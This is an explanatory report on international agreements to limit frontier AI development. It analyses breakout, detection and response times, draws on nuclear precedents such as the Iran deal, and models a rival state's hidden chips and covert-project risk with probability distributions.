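# Uncertainty about a rival state's AI breakout time and worst-case planning

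## Breakout time, detection time and what it means to plan for the worst

Governments that fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or fear a rival developing it first, could agree to limit its development. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, most centred on the United States and China, where most of the leading work takes place. Under any of them, a state that complies gives up progress, and a rival that cheats in secret may gain an irreversible lead. An agreement therefore protects its parties only if each would detect cheating and respond before that lead became decisive. The time they have to do so depends on how fast a cheating state could advance, which no other state can measure exactly.

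*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban any training run (the computation that produces a new model) above 10^24 arithmetic operations and have authorities approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research into better training methods and forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that lets analysts add up chips of different kinds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would most want to rule out a covert project, meaning AI development that another party hides from it.

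### The timing condition

Breakout time is the time a state would need, from the decision to break an agreement, to reach the capability that the agreement exists to prevent. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other party knows of it with enough confidence to act. Response time runs from that moment until the other party's answer takes effect. The agreement protects its parties on one condition:

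detection time + response time < breakout time

The response window, breakout time minus response time, is how long a violation can go undetected before a response would come too late.

The condition turns up in quite different settings. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, state it for a world with no agreement at all, in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects: they must detect and respond faster than any one country's breakout time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes it as an inequality for an agreed pause. A leading country has stopped, a following country secretly carries on, and the leader stays ahead only if the delay in noticing plus the delay in restarting is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. (If the pause is due to end sooner than that anyway, the remaining months count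 instead.)

Suppose a state believes that its rival's breakout time is 12 months. Its intelligence services and inspectors would need five months to establish a violation, and its response would need three more to take effect. The response would therefore be in place four months before the rival reaches the goal. Because the response takes three months, the response window is nine months, and detection at month five falls well inside it.

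Now suppose the true breakout time is six months, while detection and response take as long as before. The response window is then only three months. Detection at month five comes two months too late, and by the time the response takes effect at month eight, the rival has had the forbidden capability for two months. To be safe again, the state would have to cut its detection time to under three months or its response time to under one month. Until the rival cheats, the state cannot tell this case from the previous one, because it cannot observe the true breakout time. It therefore does not know whether its agreement protects it.

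The example also assumes that the violation begins on the day of the decision. A careful cheat might spend the first two months of the breakout time on preparations that the agreement permits, when there would be no violation for inspectors to find. In the 12-month case, the other side's response would then take effect at month ten, halving the four-month margin.

Response time is easy to leave out of the calculation, and arms control debates have long neglected it. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained in 1961 that the debate was all about inspection, when "detecting violations is not enough". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews his argument. Iklé doubted that governments would keep up economic sanctions for long. He also saw little deterrence in measures that merely restored the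 earlier military balance, since a cheat who expected nothing worse would risk little by trying. For AI, the possible responses differ a good deal in speed. In Gan's model, the injured country restarts its own development. Barnett and Scher describe escalation from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. A government that has the means to respond but lacks the political will has, in effect, a very long response time.

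### One year from a bomb

The practice of judging an agreement by breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy, above all the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework negotiators reached that spring, defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. It estimated this at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least one year for at least ten years.

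The 2015 nuclear deal limited the factors that determine Iran's breakout time. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and to run only 5,060 of those. It also agreed to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, compared with the roughly 90 percent needed for a weapon.

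Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work still needed to produce enough material for one bomb, divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a month. Having fewer centrifuges lengthens it, and so does starting with a smaller and less enriched stock. The stock matters more than one might guess because most of the work comes early. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), uranium enriched to 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By convention, "enough for one bomb" means 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear device.

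The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains that Iran already had the scientific and industrial capacity to build a bomb, so the realistic aim of the Iran nuclear deal was to make breakout slower and less attractive. Supporters of the deal presented its one-year breakout time as a buffer in which other governments could react. An AI agreement could usefully follow the same approach by first settling how long the other parties need to react, then setting physical limits so that a cheating state would need longer than that to break out.

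Breakout time has two gaps that also matter for AI. First, it covers only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, and building the bomb itself would take at least several more months. Stopping there makes some sense because the later steps are easier to hide, but two analysts who choose different end points will report very different breakout times for the same country even if they agree on every fact. Second, a calculation based on declared centrifuges doesn't estimate how long a country would need at secret sites. US intelligence agencies thought that Iran, if it ever decided to build a weapon, would more likely use undeclared facilities, which specialists call "sneak-out".

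Nor does a breakout time measure intent. Every country has one, as the Arms Control Association points out, including countries with no wish for a bomb. And a deal can fail while the timing condition holds: the United States left this one in 2018, when Iran was still keeping to the limits. (American and Israeli estimates of Iran's progress have a long and instructive record of their own.)

### What sets the time for AI

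Barnett and Scher borrow the term almost unchanged, defining breakout time as how long a country would take to develop dangerous AI capabilities, or to carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. It depends mostly on four inputs.

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. A state that has to build a site for them before it can start faces a real delay, though a shorter one than for most heavy industry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites about four months for the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site. A state that already has hidden chips skips that stage, so the size of any hidden stock matters a lot. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing capacity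 as the leader.

Algorithmic know-how is knowledge of methods that let a developer get more capability from the same chips. Much of it spreads from the leaders to everyone else. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from this diffusion, but Gan did not measure that share. It is the value required to match the model's assumed lag and catch-up time. A cheating country also has less work to do if it starts from a strong model, whether permitted or stolen, than if it must train one from scratch. Staff are the hardest input to quantify. Some know-how exists only in the heads of experienced people, and a covert project has to recruit them without anyone noticing their absence elsewhere.

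These inputs can substitute for one another, so fewer chips and a better starting model may give the same breakout time as more chips and a worse one. An analyst can at least calculate breakout time for uranium by division, but no accepted formula converts chips, methods, models and people into months. There is also no equivalent of the 25 kilograms used for uranium because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, which is why they set their own limits low.

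A stock of half-enriched uranium shortens the time needed to build a bomb because part of the work is done, but it does not make the centrifuges turn faster. A better AI model is closer to the goal and also speeds up the remaining work, because it helps its makers write code, run experiments and build its successor. Gan's model assumes that, with the same computing capacity, research goes ten times as fast at the top of its capability scale as at the bottom. At full speed, going from bottom to top takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half and about three on the second. If anything like that is true, an agreement that allows models halfway up the scale gives up far more than half of the warning time.

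Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a follower who cheats later has more of it to use. The time needed to catch the frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. In the earlier example, detection takes five months and response takes three. Those eight months leave a comfortable margin at the start, barely fit after one year, and are too long after two. The exact numbers come from an illustrative scenario and deserve little weight, but the direction follows from the assumption that capacity keeps growing. The Iran deal dealt with the corresponding problem by restricting work on advanced centrifuges as well as the number of old ones.

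### Leaving room for error

A proposal published in September 2026 openly applies the Iranian design to AI. Its author argues that a pause should cap models below the highest level that seems harmless, low enough to keep breakout time to at least two to three years. Breakout time here means how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted level to grave danger, which the proposal defines as AI that can improve itself without human help or can enable biological attacks on people.

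The author thinks one year would be enough for governments to react, reasoning loosely that slow institutions often hold their top-level meetings annually. The other two years of the three-year target are margin, because AI progress feeds on itself and is harder to forecast than enrichment. The author would rather aim for three years and end up with one than aim for one and end up with four months.

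Both pairs of numbers allow for a true figure about a third of the estimate. The proposal offers no data for that factor. If the factor is right, the lower end of the target is too low, because a two-year estimate could mean only eight months, short of the one-year floor. The author also guesses that at current rates self-improving AI is only one to two years away, so governments would have to create the extra breakout time. They could tighten the limits on chips. They could also destroy the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, of the strongest systems now in use, and the author is inclined to think they should.

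This is worst-case planning in a mild form. An analyst's best estimate is the middle of the range that the analyst thinks possible, usually the median. Worst-case planning means choosing policy as if the rival's breakout time were the shortest plausible one instead. Nuclear inspectors do it as a matter of routine. To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA uses estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components, and those estimates assume that every necessary plant already exists, that the state has tested its processes, and that the non-nuclear parts are finished. Few states would be so well prepared. (The agency's own "detection time" is a different quantity from the one defined earlier: it is the time available for noticing a step towards a bomb, rather than the time that noticing takes.)

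When the IAEA plans for the worst, it carries out some extra inspections. The September proposal would impose a much heavier burden, but all the parties would accept it together and in advance. Planning for the worst is harder for a state that has already signed and begins to suspect that its rival's breakout time is six months, not twelve. It cannot lengthen that time alone, but it can spy harder, keep its own laboratories ready to restart at short notice, ask for stricter terms, or withdraw.

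An agreement is stable if each party, given what it believes about the other, prefers staying and complying to leaving or cheating. This test is related to the timing condition but distinct from it. Gan notes that a country can be better off making a secret advance than complying, even if monitoring exposes the advance, in which case good detection has not made the agreement stable. An agreement can also be unstable when a state believes it is vulnerable even though its rival is keeping every promise. That state could leave without cheating, since most treaties let a party withdraw after a period of notice.

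Suppose two states both comply with an AI agreement. Each state's best estimate of the other's breakout time satisfies the timing condition, but each can also imagine a shorter breakout time that does not. If both plan for the shorter time, can that uncertainty alone make the agreement unstable?

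## What a state cannot see of a rival's AI capacity

Whether uncertainty about a rival's AI capacity could unsettle an agreement depends partly on how large the uncertainty is. Most public estimates concern China, because most of the people who publish them are Americans who want to know whether US export controls are working. The evidence is much better for chips than for anything else. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an analyst can start from factory output and try to work out where the chips went. Methods leave no such record. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the United Nations gives as a reason to build verification around hardware that chips are physical and countable, whereas people can easily copy and share data and algorithms.

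Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public, but they also have gaps. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the US government believed the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's latest chips and had a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia. The government was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them.

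### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing capacity in China and 3 percent of the world's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, China would have got more capacity from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories together.

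The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence concerns chips that leave legitimate supply chains outside China and comes mainly from indictments and investigative journalism. The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have imported about 111,000 H100-equivalents more than its data centres contain. These are mostly allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

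Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected cases by assuming that about 25 percent of diverted capacity is detected, though the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about a quarter and a third of cases, respectively. After discounts for false reports and failed shipments, the diversion method gives a median of 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

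Resale evidence comes from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers have to be visible enough to find customers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

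Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated outcomes, with more weight on diversion, to reach its estimate of 660,000. The averaging makes the final range narrower than either original range. This is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and they may not be, because both methods depend on what reporters and prosecutors noticed. If a large buyer arranged its own imports, without dealers and without attracting an investigation, neither body of evidence would show it, and Epoch AI's allowance for such buyers is a guess.

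Other estimates are similar but provide limited confirmation because they are not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk based a later estimate on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. These estimates are also sensitive to single events. When the Supermicro case became public, the ChinaTalk analyst's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

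Customs records offer more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that gap would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Federal Reserve staff (2026) likewise treat the available figures for China's computing capacity as lower bounds.

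### China's total, including what it rents

Smuggling is only one part of the total. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), one analyst added up every source of supply and a colleague separately estimated demand. The supply count came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source of capacity | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
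| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 7.0 |
| Rented foreign cloud capacity | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

Legal chip purchases are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The number of Chinese-made chips is also fairly well documented, but their quality isn't. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing capacity when measured by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that rated speed may not reflect real performance.

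Rented capacity is the largest item and among the least certain. The analyst asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. Unlike chips in China, much of this capacity sits in data centres in Southeast Asia, so an agreement binding the host countries could cut it off. The analyst doubted that Chinese developers could use it for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. One reader replied that rules against exporting Chinese users' data were probably the bigger obstacle. Without rented capacity, the total is about 1.8 million, close to the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies.

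The demand count also came to 2.8 million, which the newsletter took as a sign that both counts might be right. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand count depends heavily on an assumption about how many of China's chips are busy. ChinaTalk's second analyst first estimated that the work Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to video generation, would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, so the analyst divided by 55 percent to get 431,000, then added 128,000 for training. The total, about 558,000, is meant as the fewest chips that could do the observed work. The analyst then multiplied it by five, assuming that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are busy at any moment. At 30 percent the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million. The analyst took these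 percentages from conversations and common opinion in the industry.

A demand count is also poorly suited to detecting cheating, because it works from visible uses of AI and a covert project has no public users. The analyst allowed 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, military and industrial uses, called this the least certain number in the exercise, and noted that military use "leaves essentially no public trace".

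National totals also overstate the computing power a single project could use, since thousands of firms and institutions own the chips. The government could try to pool them. In 2022, China launched a National Unified Computing Power Network, which CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes as the country's most ambitious effort to pool computing resources, much as an electrical grid pools power.

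### Chips with no known owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have an identifiable owner. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI for a world total of about 20 million of them.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

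Even the figures for traced chips are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip makers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending, rather than following individual chips from the factory. The data leave smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, so those chips must be counted under other headings, presumably the 3.36 million in most cases. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would account for about a fifth of that 3.36 million.

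Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had looked only for large sites, and those it had located held only 15 percent of the world's stock. They think outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner doesn't try to hide them, though this threshold rests on a single study of satellite images. If a state does try to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000, though the larger would be difficult to conceal.

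A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about 12 days. DeepSeek reported that the run used about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips that each count as one H100-equivalent, although the research leading up to it took many more. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

### Plan A's estimate of a covert project

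The figures so far cover what outsiders can't account for today, when China has no duty to report anything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate what would still be missing under an agreement that imposed such a duty. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI development jointly, and each government then tries to locate all the other's chips.

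Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Giant data centres are hard to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia would lead to most of the other chips. The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and Plan A is meant to finish before then.

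The hidden share comes from a supplement on covert projects, whose main estimate readers discuss under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the same group. The supplement estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. This assumes that the effort began one year before the deal, faced competent American enforcement, and had to avoid giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 0.5 percent, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of about 300 million. That is some 14 times the stock of late 2025, or roughly what three more years would bring at the current rate of growth.

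The estimate depends on the conditions it assumes. Presumably, a project that began three years before the deal could acquire more, and one that faced a government willing to act on strong suspicion could keep less. The estimate also describes the project at the start of the deal and does not account for the chance that someone discovers it later.

Alexander's 1.5 percent is just above the top of the supplement's range and three times its median, so the scenario already allows for something close to the worst case. But Alexander writes at one point that the United States could be confident of seeing 98.5 percent of China's chips, while the supplement's range is a share of the world's chips. China has received only about a tenth of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If its share of the world's stock is the same, 0.5 percent of the world's chips would be 5 percent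 of China's, and 1.4 percent would be 14 percent, so American inspectors could miss one Chinese chip in seven and still be within the estimate.

For comparison, smuggled chips alone came to about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the top of the Plan A range. The covert project estimate is lower because it supposes that both governments have opened their records and sites, so it depends on that cooperation working well. (How well inspections and chip accounting could work is a separate question.)

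Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that such a small share would be harmless for so long. One commenter estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match well over a million brains. A covert project that found a method as efficient as the brain's would then have plenty of hardware. A member of the group answered that Plan A lets computing capacity grow while holding back progress in algorithms because methods, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. The commenter also asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. The plan doesn't rule that out, though the project would have to do it with a small fraction of the world's chips.

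Another critic, in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, asked whether the model allows for a brain-like architecture. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less computing capacity than the leaders use have been rare. This is a reasonable starting point, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to look for such improvements. It is less reassuring about a state that has few chips and can't get more, because that state would put all its effort into the search.

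The group says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that it remains substantially uncertain about them. The 0.5 percent is best taken as the considered judgement of a few people who have thought about the problem longer than most. The claim that a covert project would need over a decade is less certain, because it depends on know-how as well as chips.

### Know-how and unreleased models

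A chip can be in only one place at a time, and the world can't have more chips than factories have made, so an analyst can subtract the chips accounted for to set an upper limit on the rest. An analyst can't estimate a limit on algorithmic know-how this way, because a researcher can share a method and still have it, and there is no factory record of how many people have learned it. Know-how also has no natural unit. One good idea may matter more than a hundred small ones, and how much it matters may depend on how many chips its owner has to run it on.

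Outsiders learn a good deal from what developers publish. If a company releases a model's weights, anyone can test the model and see how large it is. Papers describe training methods and sometimes costs. But developers choose what to disclose. The ChinaTalk analyst who used DeepSeek's figure for V3 multiplied it by 1.5 to account for probable underreporting, arguing that Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to report low figures because these make them look efficient and seem to need fewer chips.

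A strong published model shows that its maker could do at least that well, but the model alone may not show how. The maker may have better methods or more chips than outsiders thought, or it may have used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Fortune concluded from reports of covert distillation by Chinese laboratories that American companies are in less danger of losing their lead if those laboratories need distillation to equal American models. Whether a developer depends on distillation matters more under an agreement that stops the leaders. A developer that does would slow down because it would run out of stronger models to copy, while one with better methods of its own could keep going.

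Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of about five and a half. Nobody has published a comparable range for a rival's know-how, and it isn't clear what quantity it would measure. This gap is the hardest part of estimating a breakout time from ranges like these.

The best model that a rival has finished but not released is harder still to assess. Developers test their models before releasing them and may never release some of them, and a military laboratory would have strong reasons not to. Outsiders can test only the models they are allowed to use, so a country's strongest public model shows only the minimum it can do. Satellite images don't help much, because a data centre looks the same from above whatever model it runs. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's researchers, who map American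 sites, concede that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre they may not know who uses it or how much.

### The next few years, and intent

Better intelligence could in principle show how many chips a rival has and how good its best model is, but not how fast either will change. Worldwide sales of AI computing capacity now double about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than the six-month doubling Gan assumed for capacity during a pause, but a count still goes out of date within a year. ChinaTalk's demand analyst considered two-, five- and tenfold growth in the use of Chinese AI models during 2026, which implied a national stock of about 5, 11 or 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, though the analyst thought the last figure improbable.

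China's supply of AI chips depends heavily on politics. In April 2025 the United States banned sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It lifted the ban in July, and China then restricted imports itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Progress in algorithms is at least as hard to predict, and it may reduce the number of chips that a covert project needs.

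The smuggling figures measure outsiders' uncertainty about China's stock of chips, but they are weak evidence that anyone in China plans to break an AI agreement. The smugglers evaded American export controls when no such agreement existed, and the owners of these chips might declare them under one. With so many dealers and small buyers involved, the Chinese government quite possibly doesn't have an exact count either. If so, it could sign an agreement in good faith and still submit a wrong declaration.

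Some documents do bear on intent. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes, from thousands of procurement notices that the Chinese military published over three years, that the military is buying advanced American chips, as well as AI models that developers trained on American hardware or distilled from American models. This is good evidence that the military wants capable AI, as most large militaries do. It is little evidence of whether China's leaders would cheat on a treaty, and a secret programme would be unlikely to publish its purchases. Leaders could also decide to cheat after signing, and no intelligence service could discover that decision before they made it.

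### What Beijing cannot see

Chinese analysts also have an incomplete view of American AI capacity. The hardware is easier to count, because listed companies report their revenue and capital spending every quarter, but it is much less clear how companies use it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the capacity they use. The five larger companies divide theirs between renting it out, training and running models in their own laboratories, and improving products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI can't say which of these uses takes the most.

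The size of the American stock also makes a small diversion harder to notice. About 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A covert project with 0.5 percent of the world's stock would need about a twentieth of China's stock but less than a hundredth of the American stock. To rule out a project of that size, Chinese inspectors would therefore have to account for American chips several times more precisely than American inspectors would have to account for Chinese ones.

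Beijing can see less of American models than of any other part of American AI capacity. DeepSeek publishes its weights and some of its training costs, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights and methods private. Chinese researchers can test the models on sale but not those that an American laboratory has finished and is holding back, and they can't be sure how far ahead of the public models these are.

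## Writing a rival's breakout time as a probability distribution

The gaps in what each side can see matter to a government mainly because they affect the chance that a cheating rival would finish before a response took effect. A best estimate of the rival's breakout time doesn't give that chance. In the earlier example, the best estimate was 12 months, four more than the eight needed for detection and response. But 12 months is only the middle of a range, and if the range is wide, a good part of it lies below eight. An analyst can show how much by giving a probability distribution, which divides 100 percent probability among all the times the rival might need.

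### Naming the event

The analyst first has to decide which event to time. For Iran, Gary Samore of Brandeis University gives separate time frames for breakout and sneak-out. Even the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium is not a sharp threshold, because a designer who compresses the uranium with large amounts of high explosive needs somewhat less, as the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* points out.

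AI breakout time might usefully be defined as the number of months from an order by the rival's leaders until a hidden laboratory finishes training a model that can do a senior AI researcher's job unaided, assuming the state gives the project everything it can without exposing it. Anyone who later saw the project's records could date that milestone, which would be impossible with a vaguer one such as "dangerous AI". The assumption about state support keeps analysts from lengthening the estimate just because they think the rival probably won't try.

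The start of a breakout can also be hard to pin down. The Philadelphia think tank FPRI (2015) criticised the idea of lengthening Iran's breakout time by having it continually convert or export the uranium it enriched. Iran could begin a breakout by feigning trouble at the conversion plant or delays in shipping, and its stock would be far above the cap by the time other governments were sure what was happening. An AI developer could gain time in the same way by reporting a large batch of chips as faulty. Breakout time is measured from the decision to break out, so it includes this ambiguous phase.

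### From inputs to a range

The simplest formula copies the one for uranium:

breakout time = work needed ÷ (hidden compute × efficiency)

Work needed is the computing the goal would take with today's methods, measured in H100-years (one H100 running for a year). Hidden compute is the number of H100-equivalents the project runs, and efficiency is how much its methods get from each chip relative to today's methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal takes 200,000 H100-years and the rival has 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents and uses today's methods. Its breakout time is then 12 months.

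The hidden stock might be half or twice the estimate, the work might be greater or smaller by a factor of 1.5, and efficiency by a factor of 1.4. If these are 90 percent ranges, each input has a 5 percent chance of falling below its range and a 5 percent chance of falling above it. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates the breakout time, and repeats this 10,000 times. Roughly 50 percent of the results are under 12 months, 22 percent under 8, and 5 percent under 5. If detection and response together take 8 months, the chance of being too late is therefore about 22 percent.

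The results follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The true time can't fall below zero, and it is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. This shape arises naturally when an answer comes from multiplying and dividing several uncertain quantities. In the example, breakout has a one in twenty chance of taking less than 5 months (the median divided by 2.4) and the same chance of taking more than 29 months (the median times 2.4).

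The same figures can be calculated by hand. The standard deviation on the log scale is ln(2.4) / 1.645 = 0.53. Eight months is 0.41 below the median on that scale, or 0.76 standard deviations, and 22 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. The first percentile is about 3.5 months, meaning the rival has a 1 percent chance of breaking out sooner than that.

If the analyst halves the spread and the median stays at 12 months, the one-in-twenty point rises from 5 months to 7.7, and the chance that the government responds too late falls from 22 percent to about 6. To get the same reduction with the wider spread, the government would have to lengthen its rival's median breakout time to 18 months, or cut its own detection and response time from 8 months to 5.3. Better intelligence can therefore reduce the risk as much as six more months of breakout time would, although it may also move the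 median, sometimes downwards.

Narrowing the range can raise the estimated chance of responding too late. If detection and response together took 14 months, longer than the best estimate of breakout time, that chance would be 61 percent with the wide distribution and 72 percent with the narrow one. The government would be in time only if breakout took longer than its best estimate, which is less likely under the narrow distribution.

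The eight-month figure is also uncertain. If it is a median, with a 5 percent chance that the true value is more than about 15 months, the chance of being too late rises from 22 percent to 27 percent.

Real ranges for AI would probably be wider than these invented ones. The supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a range for a covert project's share of the world's chips that spans a factor of fourteen. A project with ten times the chips doesn't go ten times as fast, and how much faster it does go is uncertain. In a list of open research questions, *Plan A* puts the slowdown from a tenfold cut in research compute at a factor of six, with an 80 percent range from 3.5 to 8. At the central figure, the best-supplied covert project in the fourteenfold range would be nearly eight times as fast as the worst-supplied. That spread alone, around a median of 12 months, would raise the chance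 of being too late to about 31 percent.

Other modellers expect chips to matter less. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress in Gan's model, but nearly triples it under the AI Futures Project's central estimate. A fuller simulation would also need to run month by month, because the rival's own AI models speed up its later research and any new chips add to its capacity.

### How nuclear analysts have done it

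Two kinds of nuclear model are the closest precedents, one for a state starting nearly from nothing and one for a state that already has centrifuges. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) models a covert project the way a construction manager would, as about 200 tasks, from diverting uranium ore concentrate to building the weapons, with some 600 rules about which task must come before which. The longest chain of dependent tasks, known as the critical path, sets the earliest finishing date. Extra spending shortens the project only if it goes to tasks on that path, and only down to a minimum that no amount of money can reduce.

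With a budget of $190 million, their imagined state needed 338 weeks, or six and a half years, to complete its first small batch of weapons. Doubling all its resources cut this only to 260 weeks. If it began with 300 kilograms of stolen highly enriched uranium, enough for the whole batch, it still needed 208 weeks. A state with a working centrifuge prototype and a supply of uranium gas needed 216 weeks. So a breakout time that counts only the time needed to produce the bomb material would leave out most of this beginner's schedule, though a state with Iran's experience would presumably complete the remaining steps much faster.

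All four figures are the earliest possible dates for given resources. Harney and colleagues assumed that the state plans perfectly, and noted that a project with worse planning would take longer. They did not estimate how likely any date was. An analyst could turn their network into a distribution by giving each task a range of durations and simulating the project. The median finish would be later than the date calculated from typical task times, because a step that depends on several tasks has to wait for the slowest. If two parallel tasks each have an independent 50% chance of finishing within a year, the chance that both do is 25%. An AI training run also has to wait for several tasks, since it can't begin until the site, chips and staff are all in place.

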